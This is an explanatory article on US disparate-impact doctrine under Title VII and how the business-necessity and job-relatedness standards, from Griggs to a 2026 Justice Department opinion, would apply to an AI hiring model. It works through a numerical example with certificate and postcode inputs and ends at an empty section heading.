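# Business necessity, job-relatedness and the group disparities an AI model may keep

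## Disparate impact, its three steps and a hiring example

Disparate impact is a doctrine of United States anti-discrimination law. It makes an employer liable for a neutral practice, such as a test, a degree requirement or a scoring model, that disadvantages one protected group more than another, unless the employer can justify the practice. In employment, the doctrine comes under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. It dates from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991.

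Employers now use AI models to score video interviews and screen applications, and a model trained on past records tends to reproduce the group differences in them. The law may let an employer act on some of those differences. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, which measures and limits group disparities in models' outputs, have borrowed this legal idea to decide which of a model's inputs are allowed to carry group differences into its output. But Congress and the courts developed the idea for lawsuits, in which two parties argue over one practice, and it is hard to convert into a quantity computed from data.

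### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. Under *§ 2000e–2* of title 42 of the U.S. Code, an employer may not refuse to hire someone "because of" race, sex or another listed trait. A plaintiff can win by showing that the trait was one motivating factor among several. A recruiter who throws out women's résumés commits disparate treatment, and so does an employer who adopts a neutral-looking test to keep women out. Neither can use business necessity as a defence.

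Under the established reading, a disparate-impact claim does not require proof of motive. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes a case from 2021, when Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. A trucking company had rejected women for driving jobs solely because of a test. It had no evidence that the test related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully. The EEOC secured relief for them under the disparate-impact provisions without having to show that anyone at the company wanted to exclude women.

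Most disputes over AI hiring tools concern disparate impact rather than disparate treatment, because it is hard to attribute intent to a model. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), a technical assistance document, dealt with how the existing rules on impact may apply to selection tools that use AI. However, *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) notes that some people think a model that takes a protected trait as an input should face a disparate-treatment analysis, and that the arrival of "reasoning" models, whose outputs seem to state intentions, has led others to consider the same.

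The federal government now disputes the established reading. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), Justice Department lawyers argue that the doctrine properly covers only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. They worry that, because nearly every hiring process disadvantages some protected group, liability for effects alone pushes employers to choose people by race. Burrows replies that the law forbids only unjustified impact and protects workers of every group equally. The opinion has not changed the statute. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue under it, as the law firm Ogletree noted in July 2026.

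### The three steps

Subsection (k) of the statute sets out what each party has to prove.

The plaintiff must first show that the employer uses "a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact". An unbalanced workforce is not enough by itself. She has to identify the practice, and if she challenges several, she has to show that each one causes a disparity. However, if she can demonstrate that the elements of the employer's decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. This exception could matter a good deal for machine learning. An employer who shows that the challenged practice did not cause the disparity does not have to justify the practice.

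Once the plaintiff has shown this, the employer must demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Title VII defines neither phrase. Employers usually rely on validation, which is evidence that a selection procedure measures or predicts something that matters for the job. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court required the employer only to produce some evidence of a justification, and left the plaintiff to persuade the court that the justification failed. Congress overrode that part of the ruling in 1991, as the Office of Legal Counsel recounts, so the employer should now lose if the evidence on necessity is evenly balanced.

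At the third step, the burden returns to the plaintiff. Even a justified practice is unlawful if she shows that an alternative practice would serve the employer's legitimate needs with a smaller disparity, and the employer "refuses to adopt" it. The U.S. Code gives almost no detail about what counts as an alternative. It refers to the law "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*.

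The statute joins two routes to liability with an "or": the employer fails to justify the practice, or it justifies the practice but refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. An employer that cannot justify its model therefore loses at the second step, and the plaintiff never has to produce another model. Cen and colleagues mistakenly treat all three steps as required when they write that a successful claim requires the plaintiff to establish a less discriminatory alternative. The error matters because, as their paper explains, building a rival to a large commercial model takes computing power, data and expertise that few plaintiffs have, and developers often refuse access to their models and data, claiming trade secrets.

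Cen and colleagues also picture the steps for an AI model on a graph, with the size of the group disparity on one axis and the model's performance on the other. The first step locates the contested model on the disparity axis, the second locates it on the performance axis, and the third is a search for another model with less disparity and performance at least as good. They note that the graph leaves out several nuances. One of the larger ones is that "job related" and "performs well" may not mean the same thing.

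### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Evidence at the first step usually begins with selection rates. A group's selection rate is the number of its members selected divided by the number who applied. Under the EEOC's *§ 1607.4* (2024), if one group's rate is less than four-fifths (80%) of the other's, federal enforcement agencies will generally regard that as evidence of adverse impact, the regulation's term for this kind of disparity. The section is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978.

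The calculation is the same whichever group has the lower selection rate. In San José State University's *"4/5 Rule" Example*, an employer selects 40 of 100 men (40%) and 30 of 50 women (60%). Four-fifths of the women's rate is 48%. The men's rate is below that, which is evidence of adverse impact on men, even though the employer selected more men than women.

Four-fifths is a rule of thumb, and the regulation allows exceptions in both directions. A ratio below 0.8 may not amount to adverse impact where the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. If ten people apply from each group and the employer selects five from the first and three from the second, the ratio is 0.6, but one more selection from the second group would raise it to 0.8. A ratio above 0.8 may still amount to adverse impact where the difference is both statistically and practically significant.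 With 1,000 applicants per group and selection rates of 48% and 40%, the ratio is 0.83, yet chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large.

The EEOC may soon rescind the Guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to Ogletree, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already issued a rule removing references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. Rescission would remove an official benchmark, but the statutory first step would remain, and plaintiffs would still compare selection rates.

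### The example

An employer receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. It knows whether each applicant holds a certificate for the job (T = 1 if they do, T = 0 if they don't) and whether they live in a favoured postcode (P = 1 if they do, P = 0 if they don't). In group A, 60% hold a certificate and 70% live in a favoured postcode. In group B, 40% hold a certificate and 30% live in a favoured postcode. Within each group T and P are independent, so certificate holders are as likely as the rest of their group to live in a favoured postcode.

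A model estimates each applicant's chance of success in the job from these two facts. It does not receive the applicant's group.

score = 0.10 + 0.40 × T + 0.20 × P

The employer then shortlists each applicant with a probability equal to their score, so someone with a score of 0.50 has an even chance. The expected numbers are as follows.

| Certificate | Favoured postcode | Score | Applicants from A | Shortlisted from A | Applicants from B | Shortlisted from B |
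|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.70 | 420 | 294 | 120 | 84 |
| Yes | No | 0.50 | 180 | 90 | 280 | 140 |
| No | Yes | 0.30 | 280 | 84 | 180 | 54 |
| No | No | 0.10 | 120 | 12 | 420 | 42 |
| All | All | | 1,000 | 480 | 1,000 | 320 |

Real employers seldom shortlist by lottery. The example uses one to keep the arithmetic simple, because each group's shortlisting rate then equals its average score. The way an employer uses the scores also affects the gap. If this employer shortlisted everyone with a score of 0.50 or more, every certificate holder would get through and nobody else would. The rates would be 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 points from the same scores.

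With the lottery, the rates are 48% and 32%. The gap is 16 points and the ratio is 0.67, well below four-fifths. Group B would need 64 more people on the shortlist to reach the four-fifths threshold. The gap is also too large to be an accident of small numbers, because it is more than seven times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation in the difference). A plaintiff from group B would have strong evidence for the first step.

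She would have much less evidence of disparate treatment, because applicants from A and B in the same row of the table get the same score. The whole gap comes from how the two groups are distributed across the rows. For example, 420 applicants from A have both advantages, compared with 120 from B. Unless the employer picked the certificate or the postcode in order to exclude group B, the dispute is about disparate impact, and the outcome depends on whether the employer can justify the factors the model uses.

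If the certificate attests to skills that the job calls for, it is a candidate for an explanatory feature, an input that differs between groups and that someone offers as a legitimate reason for a difference in outcomes. The postcode looks like a proxy, an input that carries information about group membership and has no accepted justification of its own. The model may give it weight because people from that postcode succeeded more often in the employer's past records, but nobody has offered a reason related to the work.

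Of the 1,000 applicants who live in the favoured postcode, 700 come from A, as do 600 of the 1,000 who hold the certificate. Both inputs carry information about group, and both raise the predicted chance of success. The table alone is not enough to tell the inputs apart, because that requires a judgement about why each one predicts success.

### Causal diagrams and fairness constraints

Selection rates also don't show why fewer applicants from B hold the certificate. Some fairness researchers think the reason affects whether the gap is acceptable, and they set out their assumptions in a causal diagram. Each point in the diagram is a variable, and an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. The simplest diagram for the example has two routes from group to shortlisting, one through the certificate and one through the postcode. The certificate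 and the postcode are mediators, variables on a causal path between the protected trait and the outcome. No arrow runs straight from group to shortlisting, because the model does not receive the group. Researchers can use such a diagram to try to measure the part of the trait's effect that follows a chosen route, which they call a path-specific effect.

A background factor is associated with group and affects another variable, but is not a result of group membership. Suppose that most of A's applicants grew up in a region with many training centres and most of B's in a region with few. Region would then affect who gets a certificate. Some or all of the difference between 60% and 40% would be due to region, and an analyst who had drawn the simpler diagram would wrongly attribute all of it to group. Both diagrams fit the table equally well, so choosing between them requires outside knowledge,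 which people can disagree about. If discrimination in housing had pushed B's families into the region with few training centres, region would be another mediator.

Whatever the diagram, a developer who wants to limit a disparity needs an instruction that a training procedure can follow. Developers ordinarily train a model by adjusting it until its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions miss, is as low as they can get it. A fairness constraint is an extra condition that the model has to meet at the same time. A common one limits the difference in selection rates:

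minimise loss, subject to |rate for A − rate for B| ≤ ε

Here ε (epsilon) is the largest gap the developer will accept. Setting it to zero requires equal selection rates, a condition called demographic parity. Setting it to 0.16 leaves the example's model unchanged.

A constraint of this form treats a point of disparity that comes through the certificate the same as one that comes through the postcode. An employer could even satisfy it by ignoring both facts and shortlisting every applicant with a probability of 40%, which would equalise the rates but make the shortlist useless. A constraint modelled on business necessity would have to permit the justified part of the gap and limit the rest, which requires someone to determine how large the justified part is.

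How much of the 16-point gap the model may keep depends on the standard applied. An employer who thinks that predicting success is enough justification would keep the whole gap, including the part that comes from postcode. Demographic parity would allow none of it. If the certificate is justified and the postcode is not, the model may presumably keep part of the gap. Working out how much requires a legal judgement about the certificate and a rule for dividing the gap between the two inputs.

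## How strict "business necessity" is

The judgement about the certificate depends on how much "business necessity" requires. On a strict reading, an employer may keep a practice with a disparate impact only if people can't do the job properly without whatever the practice selects for. On a loose reading, the employer needs little more than a sensible reason. Judges and government lawyers have taken both positions and several in between, and all of them can find some support in the law because Title VII doesn't define the phrase.

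### Griggs and the "manifest relationship"

Until 1965, Duke Power confined black workers at a North Carolina power station to the Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. In 1955 it began requiring a high school diploma for new hires in the other departments. The North Carolina History Project's *Griggs v. Duke Power* recounts that in 1965, when the Civil Rights Act took effect, the company extended this rule to workers who wanted to transfer out of Labor. Later that year it let workers without a diploma transfer if they scored well enough on the Wonderlic test, which measures general mental ability, and the Bennett test of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

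The Supreme Court relied on figures from outside Duke Power rather than the company's own selection rates. For the diploma requirement, it used the 1960 census, in which 34% of white men and 12% of black men in North Carolina had finished high school. For the tests, it used an EEOC decision about a different set of tests, which included the Wonderlic and the Bennett. In that case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of black candidates had passed. The black-to-white ratios are 0.35 for the diploma and 0.10 for the tests, both far below four-fifths.

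The company offered little defence of the requirements. A vice president testified that management thought they would improve the overall quality of the workforce. Nobody had studied whether they predicted performance in any particular job, and employees with neither a diploma nor a test score were still doing well in the departments concerned. The company also relied on a provision of Title VII that allows professionally developed ability tests not "designed, intended or used to discriminate". Garrow (2014), in *Toward a Definitive History of Griggs v. Duke Power Co*, explains that this wording allowed courts to hold that even an unbiased test had been used to discriminate. The Court agreed with the EEOC that the provision protects only job-related tests.

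In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power without a dissent. It held that an employer must show that a requirement that excludes black applicants has "a manifest relationship to the employment in question". The company's good faith made no difference. The Court accepted the lower courts' finding that the requirements had no discriminatory purpose, and noted in support that the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school.

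The Court's wording leaves unclear how strict the standard is. It called business necessity "the touchstone", but in the next sentence it asked whether the practice was "related to job performance", which is much easier to show. Duke Power would have lost under either standard, since it had no evidence that its practice was related to job performance.

### Dothard and Beazer

The Supreme Court's strictest language on business necessity comes from a footnote in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), where it wrote that a discriminatory practice must be "necessary to safe and efficient job performance". Alabama had refused Dianne Rawlinson a job as a prison guard because she weighed less than 120 pounds. It also required guards to be at least five feet two inches tall. Together the two minimums excluded about 41% of American women and less than 1% of men. Alabama argued that height and weight indicate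 strength, but it offered no evidence of how much strength the job took, or that people above the minimums had it. The Court replied that a state that wants strong guards can test strength directly. *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability* (National Women's Law Center, 2026) points out that the case also established that disparate-impact claims cover sex as well as race.

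Two years later the Court was much more lenient. In *New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer* (1979), the transit authority refused to hire anyone who took methadone, a treatment for heroin addiction. The trial judge had found that a strong majority of patients who had been on methadone for at least a year were free of illicit drug use, and that only about a quarter of the authority's jobs were safety-sensitive. The authority could have hired many of these patients for its other jobs without much risk. The Court doubted the plaintiffs' statistics but said the rule was job related in any case. It said the authority's goals of safety and efficiency were "significantly served by" the blanket rule, even if they did not require it, and cited the "manifest relationship" test from *Griggs*.

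So within two years the Court had said both that a practice must be necessary to good performance and that it need only significantly serve the employer's goals. Both statements are less authoritative than they look, because they are in footnotes and the difference between them did not decide either case. Alabama had produced no evidence and would have lost under a much looser test, while the Beazer plaintiffs had only a weak case that the rule caused a disparity.

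The difference between *Beazer* and *Dothard* matters more for a predictive model than it did for the employers in those cases. A model scores each applicant by what happened to other people with similar records, so it will always reject some people who would have done the job well. Under the reasoning in *Beazer*, an employer may accept those errors for the sake of a simple rule that works on average, while *Dothard* gives the employer more reason to measure applicants' ability directly.

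### Wards Cove and the 1991 Act

*Wards Cove* was about salmon canneries in Alaska, where most unskilled cannery workers were nonwhite and most workers in better-paid jobs were white. The Court set a standard close to the one in *Beazer*. A practice had to serve the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way", but it did not have to be "essential" or "indispensable". A "mere insubstantial justification" was not enough, because it would let employers discriminate through neutral-looking practices. This standard, together with the burden of persuasion on plaintiffs, made the decision very favourable to employers.

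Congress took two years to respond to *Wards Cove*. The first bill, in 1990, defined business necessity as "essential to effective job performance". Opponents said that employers would resort to quotas rather than try to prove that much, and President George H. W. Bush vetoed a softened version. The Civil Rights Act of 1991, a compromise, returned the burden of persuasion to the employer and dropped the definition. Its statement of purpose refers instead to the concepts of "business necessity" and "job related" in *Griggs* and the Court's other decisions before *Wards Cove*, which include both *Dothard* and *Beazer*. Congress also told courts to ignore everything its members had said about the issue during the debates, apart from one short memorandum, which repeats the statement of purpose almost word for word.

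The statute's wording is also mixed on how strict the test is. "Consistent with business necessity" is weaker than "required by business necessity". But a practice must be job related "for the position in question", which rules out a defence, like Duke Power's, that a requirement improves the workforce in general. Congress seems to have settled who has to prove necessity and deliberately left open how much they have to prove.

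### The Third Circuit and the looser circuits

The federal courts of appeals, which hear cases by region, or circuit, had to decide how strict "business necessity" is. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and its neighbours, set the strictest test in *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999). SEPTA, Philadelphia's transit authority, wanted fitter transit police and required applicants to run a mile and a half in 12 minutes. Almost 60% of men passed, compared with 12% of women. SEPTA's consultant had first proposed a higher standard, but lowered it after realising how few women would meet it. Some serving officers could not pass the run. A clerical error had also led SEPTA to hire one woman who failed it, and she became an excellent officer.

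The trial judge had accepted SEPTA's argument that fitter officers are better officers. The Third Circuit reversed, holding that a cutoff score with a disparate impact must measure "the minimum qualifications necessary for successful performance of the job". Nearly any employer can say that more of a useful quality is better, and if that were enough, employers could set cutoffs as high as they liked. The judges also reasoned that because Congress had rejected *Wards Cove* in 1991, it could hardly have meant to keep that case's lenient standard. This second argument is weaker. Congress did reverse the burden of proof, but *Beazer* had used much the same standard ten years before *Wards Cove*, and Congress did not reject *Beazer*.

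SEPTA met this test despite its harsh wording. When the case returned in 2002, the evidence was that people who passed the run had a 70% to 90% chance of meeting a set of job standards, and people who failed it had a 5% to 20% chance. A divided panel held that SEPTA could reasonably demand better odds than 5% to 20%. "Minimum" therefore means that people below the cutoff have too low a chance of success, even if some of them would succeed. The court did not specify what chance is too low.

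The Third Circuit had to adapt the test again in *El v. SEPTA* (2007). Douglas El had begun work driving disabled passengers for a SEPTA contractor, and lost the job over a conviction for a second-degree murder committed some 40 years earlier, when he was 15. SEPTA permanently barred people with violent convictions, and El argued that this had a disparate impact on black and Hispanic applicants. The court reframed the test around risk, because a criminal record isn't an ability that an applicant has more or less of. The policy had to distinguish accurately between applicants who pose an unacceptable risk and those who do not, and the employer had to support it with evidence rather than an appeal to common sense.

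SEPTA's evidence was thin. Its experts testified that a person with an old violent conviction remains somewhat more likely to commit violence than a person with none. But El lost because he had offered no expert of his own. The court strongly implied that future plaintiffs should bring evidence that after enough years a former offender is no more dangerous than anyone else. The EEOC has since voted to withdraw its guidance on arrest and conviction records, which had warned employers about this kind of blanket ban.

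Other circuits require less of employers, especially where safety is at stake. In *Spurlock v. United Airlines* (1972), the Tenth Circuit let the airline require a college degree and 500 hours of flight time from trainee flight officers. The court said that an employer has a "correspondingly lighter burden" where a job takes great skill and a bad hire could be disastrous. In *Fitzpatrick v. City of Atlanta* (1993), black firefighters with a skin condition that makes shaving painful challenged a ban on beards. The city feared that a beard would break the seal on a breathing mask. The firefighters pointed out that the city had allowed very short beards for years without an accident. The Eleventh Circuit rejected this argument, saying that a city should not have to wait for an accident before taking precautions. In *Griggs*, by contrast, the good record of employees without diplomas had counted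 heavily against the employer.

The Seventh Circuit reached a lenient standard by a different route in *Bew v. City of Chicago* (2001), a challenge to a police examination. It read *Griggs* as treating job-relatedness and business necessity as a single standard, so an employer who proves that a practice is job-related need not separately prove that it is necessary.

The circuits are closer in their results than in their wording. SEPTA eventually won both of its cases, and a court in the Third Circuit can still consider safety when it decides what chance of success is too low. The circuits differ more in the evidence they require, since an employer in the Third Circuit needs data on where to draw the line, while elsewhere a good argument about risk may be enough.

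### The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that sets a much more lenient standard for business necessity than even the lenient circuits do. The Justice Department says the opinion helps implement an executive order against disparate-impact liability.

1. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and equally forbids it to push private employers into doing so.
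2. Liability for effects alone does push them, because an employer who fears a lawsuit can protect itself by adjusting its decisions until the racial numbers look right.
3. If one plausible reading of a statute raises serious constitutional doubts and another avoids them, government lawyers should adopt the reading that avoids them. Lawyers call this constitutional avoidance.
4. Title VII can bear such a reading, because "necessary" often means no more than useful.
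5. An employer therefore has to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Ordinary requirements are presumptively job related, and liability follows only where the circumstances suggest that the employer probably meant to discriminate.

The lawyers also demand strict proof of causation and of an equally effective alternative, and they regard all of these limits as essential. They take their meaning of "necessary" from *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court upheld a national bank and remarked that the word often means convenient or useful. Their main model is *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Court read a provision of the Voting Rights Act about discriminatory results as requiring a strong inference of intent. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the lawyers are calling on the Court to "update" *Griggs*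 in the same way.

The worry about pressure on employers is reasonable. If an employer has a useful test but would need an expensive study to prove it necessary, it may well be cheaper to drop the test or quietly even out the numbers. A stricter standard increases this temptation, which is a real argument against the most demanding readings of *Dothard* and *Lanning*. But the standard in *Beazer* would already relieve much of the pressure. The lawyers assert, without really showing, that any standard stricter than "helpful" turns the law into a quota.

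The statute is a harder obstacle for the proposed standard, because it requires the employer to "demonstrate" job-relatedness and necessity, which Title VII defines as meeting the burdens of production and persuasion. If background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores are presumed job related, the employer has nothing to demonstrate until the plaintiff rebuts the presumption. This looks very much like the part of *Wards Cove* that Congress overrode, as the National Women's Law Center also argues in its critique. The proposed standard is also looser than *Wards Cove*, where the Court required a practice to serve the employer's goals in a significant way.

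Congress also knew how to write the rule the lawyers want. The same subsection makes a refusal to hire current users of illegal drugs unlawful only if the employer acts "with an intent to discriminate". Congress would have had little reason to single out drug rules if every disparate-impact claim already depended on probable intent. The new reading would also largely erase the difference between business necessity and the test in the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which lets employers rely on "reasonable factors other than age". The Supreme Court held in 2008 that the two tests are different.

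The opinion's best authority for a "reasonable" practice is *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 decision in which the Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but warned against pushing defendants into quotas. The Court said that defendants must have leeway to explain their policies. But it used "reasonable" when it quoted *Griggs* on a reasonable measure of job performance, and in the same sentence it said that housing developers must prove a policy is "necessary to achieve a valid interest". The lawyers' opinion includes the valid interest but omits the requirement that the policy be necessary to achieve it.

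*Griggs* is the most awkward case for the lawyers. Their examples of presumptively job-related requirements include aptitude tests and high school graduation, which are more or less what Duke Power required. The vice president's belief that the requirements would improve the workforce is surely a rational reason, so the company could well have won under the new standard. The lawyers acknowledge that the lower courts found no intent, but answer that there was at least a serious risk of it, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its new tests on the day Title VII took effect. This is plausible as history but not as a reading of the decision, because the Supreme Court accepted the finding of no intent and still ruled against the company, reasoning that Congress was concerned with "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

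Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson, law professors at Washington University in St. Louis and Columbia, replied in an essay for *Texas Law Review Online*. In the abstract, available in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they argue that the lawyers misdescribe how plaintiffs prove disparate impact, misread the text and purpose of Title VII, and invent a conflict with equal protection. They write that the law does not demand racial proportionality and that the lawyers have no evidence that it forces employers to discriminate.

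The statute supports the lawyers on proportionality. It says that nothing in Title VII requires an employer to give any group preferential treatment because of an imbalance in its workforce, and an employer with a large disparity and a good justification is not liable. But the lawyers slightly overstate the evidence when they claim that the law coerces employers across the country. Their opinion offers only an argument about incentives and one example, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which a city threw out a promotion exam after seeing the racial breakdown of the results. It gives no figures on how often employers respond this way.

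The reply is strongest on what Title VII means, but that cannot settle the whole dispute. Constitutional avoidance only helps a court choose between readings that the text allows. If Kim and Johnson are right that the text rules out the government's reading, a court still has to decide whether the law as written is constitutional, and the Supreme Court has called such questions serious but never answered them. The National Women's Law Center correctly objects that *Callais* concerned voting and a different constitutional amendment, but a majority willing to rework a long-standing test for voting cases might do the same for employment. The government's opinion is a poor account of what Title VII requires today, though it may be a better forecast of what the Court will do.

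### Who can still enforce the law

The Justice Department's opinion governs only the executive branch, and courts can reject it when private plaintiffs or states sue. The law firm Reed Smith, in *DOJ Shifts Stance on Disparate Impact*, therefore advises employers to keep their monitoring and validation, partly because a new administration could restore the old priorities. The opinion also does not extend to age discrimination, since age does not raise the same constitutional problem.

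Federal agencies have already pulled back sharply from enforcement based on disparate impact. In June 2026 the EEOC adopted an enforcement plan that puts disparate treatment ahead of disparate impact, and it has decided to stop investigations that rest on impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers are using more AI tools, which can have biases built in. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has also given up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Rescission of the Uniform Guidelines, if it goes ahead, would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply them, according to an EEOC summary cited by the National Law Review.

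An applicant who thinks a model has harmed her must still file a charge with the EEOC before she can sue under Title VII. If the agency does nothing, it gives her a notice that lets her sue on her own. But she loses the benefit of an investigation, in which the EEOC can demand the employer's records before any lawsuit begins. If nobody outside the company has seen the model's inputs and weights, those records may be most of her evidence.

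State law has become more important as a result, and two states have written rules with automated hiring in mind. California's regulations on automated decision systems, which took effect in October 2025, apply existing state discrimination law to these systems. Courts may consider whether an employer tested for bias. California defines business necessity much as *Dothard* did, requiring an overriding legitimate purpose that makes the practice "necessary to the safe and efficient operation of the business". An employer that satisfies the Justice Department could therefore be liable in California for the same model.

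Illinois, by contrast, has amended its Human Rights Act to forbid employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in hiring, or from using zip codes as a proxy for one. The amendment, in force since January 2026, does not state a business-necessity defence. Illinois courts may well read one in from the rest of the state's discrimination law, but the ban on zip codes as a proxy is explicit.

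### Does the certificate pass?

Suppose the scores in the hiring example are accurate, so that an applicant with a score of 0.50 has an even chance of succeeding in the job. About 608 of the 1,000 applicants with the certificate would then succeed (61%), compared with about 192 of the 1,000 without it (19%). This is a strong relationship, and Duke Power had no comparable evidence. But it is only a correlation in past records, and a court may want to know what the certificate attests to.

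| Authority | What the employer would have to show | Does the certificate pass? |
|---|---|---|
| *Dothard* | The skills behind the certificate are necessary for safe and efficient work | Only with evidence about the work itself |
| *Lanning* | The certificate marks the minimum qualification for success | Doubtful, as this model uses it |
| *Griggs* | The certificate has a manifest relationship to this job | Probably |
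| *Beazer* | Preferring certificate holders significantly serves the employer's goals | Yes |
| *Wards Cove* | Some evidence of the same thing, which the plaintiff must then disprove | Yes |
| Office of Legal Counsel | Preferring certificate holders is rational, convenient or helpful | Yes, without any study |

Under *Dothard*, the 192 applicants who would succeed without a certificate hurt the employer's case because they suggest that people can acquire the skills in other ways. A plaintiff would ask why the employer doesn't test the skills directly, as Alabama could have tested strength. The employer might have a good answer. If the job is wiring houses and the certificate covers electrical safety, the employer can argue that the measure of job success doesn't account for rare fires.

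Under *Lanning*, strictly requiring the certificate is easier to defend than giving it extra weight, even though the strict requirement produces the larger gap, 20 points instead of 16. People without a certificate have a 19% chance of success, just inside the 5% to 20% range that the Third Circuit thought too low in 2002. An employer that required the certificate would therefore have a respectable argument that it had found the minimum qualification. But the model only gives the certificate extra weight, and it puts 192 people without one on a shortlist of 800, so an employer using it can hardly call the certificate a minimum. The Third Circuit designed its test for a pass mark, and a court would have to adapt it before applying it to a model that adds up many small advantages.

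Under the most lenient standard, the certificate passes easily, but the postcode might pass too. Living in the favoured area raises an applicant's predicted chance of success by 20 points, and an employer could suggest that people with a short commute are more likely to arrive on time. The Office of Legal Counsel would impose liability only for a practice with no plausible relation to the job, and the commute explanation is at least plausible. The employer could then keep the whole 16-point gap, unless it was hiring in a state such as Illinois and a court found that the postcode was a proxy for group membership.

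## What makes a feature job related

In the hiring example, the certificate and the postcode both correlate with success in the employer's past records. Employers and courts have mostly relied on industrial psychologists to decide what evidence ties a feature to a job. These psychologists have studied for about a century how well tests and interviews identify good workers. Federal agencies adopted their methods in the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which also contain the four-fifths rule. The Guidelines apply to any measure or combination of measures that an employer uses to choose people, including a model's score. An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact can justify it with any of three kinds of evidence.

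### Criterion, content and construct validity

To show criterion-related validity, an employer needs data showing that the procedure predicts, or correlates significantly with, important parts of job performance. The criterion is the measure of performance, such as output, errors, absences or a supervisor's rating. In a predictive study, the employer scores applicants, hires some of them and measures their work later. In a concurrent study, it tests its current employees and compares their results with their current performance. The employer could use either design to study the certificate or the model's score.

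A selection procedure has content validity if it is a representative sample of the job, as a typing test is for a typist. For a training requirement, content validity under the Guidelines depends on how closely what people did in the training resembles what they will do at work. If candidates for the certificate have to wire and test a circuit, and the job is wiring houses, the employer has a good case without statistics on who succeeded. However, the skill has to be a prerequisite for important parts of the job, and it can't be something that new employees will learn once they start. Evidence that supports a pass/fail requirement may be too weak to support ranking people, so an employer that gives the certificate extra weight in a score may need more evidence than one that only requires it.

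Content validity is of little use for the score as a whole, because living in a postcode is not a sample of any work. The Guidelines also rule it out for traits such as personality, judgement and leadership, so an employer could not use it to defend a model that infers leadership from a video interview. The employer could use content validity to defend a model that marks a programming exercise, provided the model marks accurately, because the exercise is a sample of the work.

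To establish construct validity, an employer has to show that its procedure measures a characteristic people have, such as conscientiousness, and that the characteristic is important for success in the job. An employer that values the certificate as a sign of persistence rather than skill would have to define persistence, show that certificate holders have more of it, and show that persistent people do this job better. The Guidelines warn that this takes "extensive and arduous" research, and they normally require a criterion study as well. The learned score is even harder to justify this way, since it predicts success without measuring any characteristic the employer could name.

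That leaves criterion-related validity as the main defence for most learned scores. An employer can rely on a study from the company that sold it the model, but only if the people in the study did substantially the same work. The employer remains responsible if the evidence is inadequate. The Guidelines expressly rule out promotional literature, testimonials from sellers and data on how many other employers use the product as evidence of validity.

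### Albemarle Paper v. Moody

The Supreme Court closely examined a criterion study in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). Albemarle ran a paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, and had long reserved its skilled lines of work for white employees. It required people entering those lines to pass the Beta test of nonverbal intelligence and the Wonderlic, which Duke Power had also used. Four months before trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist to validate the tests. He spent half a day at the mill and designed a concurrent study, which mill officials carried out without his supervision. They compared the test scores of 105 employees in ten job groups with rankings by two supervisors, who judged which worker in each pair did the better job.

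The trial judge accepted the study, but the Supreme Court found four faults in it. First, the results were inconsistent. The Beta correlated significantly with performance in only three of eight lines of work, and in four job groups one form of the Wonderlic correlated significantly while the other, supposedly interchangeable form did not. Second, the rankings were hard to interpret, because nobody knew what the supervisors had counted as doing a job better, or whether they had all used the same standard. Third, most of the employees worked near the top of their lines of work, so their scores were weak evidence of what a beginner needed. Fourth, all but four of the 105 employees were white and all were experienced, whereas the company gave the tests to younger applicants without experience, many of whom were not white.

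An employer that trains a model on its current employees' appraisals can easily repeat the last three of these faults. A larger sample would probably make the patchwork of results more consistent, but it would not show what the supervisors had been rating or how people unlike the current employees would perform.

The Court relied on an earlier set of EEOC guidelines, and the 1978 Guidelines include several of the same lessons. Under them, employers should study people who resemble the applicants, develop supervisor ratings carefully because they may be biased, and keep test scores from influencing those ratings. The last point is important for AI tools because supervisors who see that a model rated a new employee highly may treat or judge her more favourably, which would make the model appear more accurate than it is.

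### How large the correlation has to be

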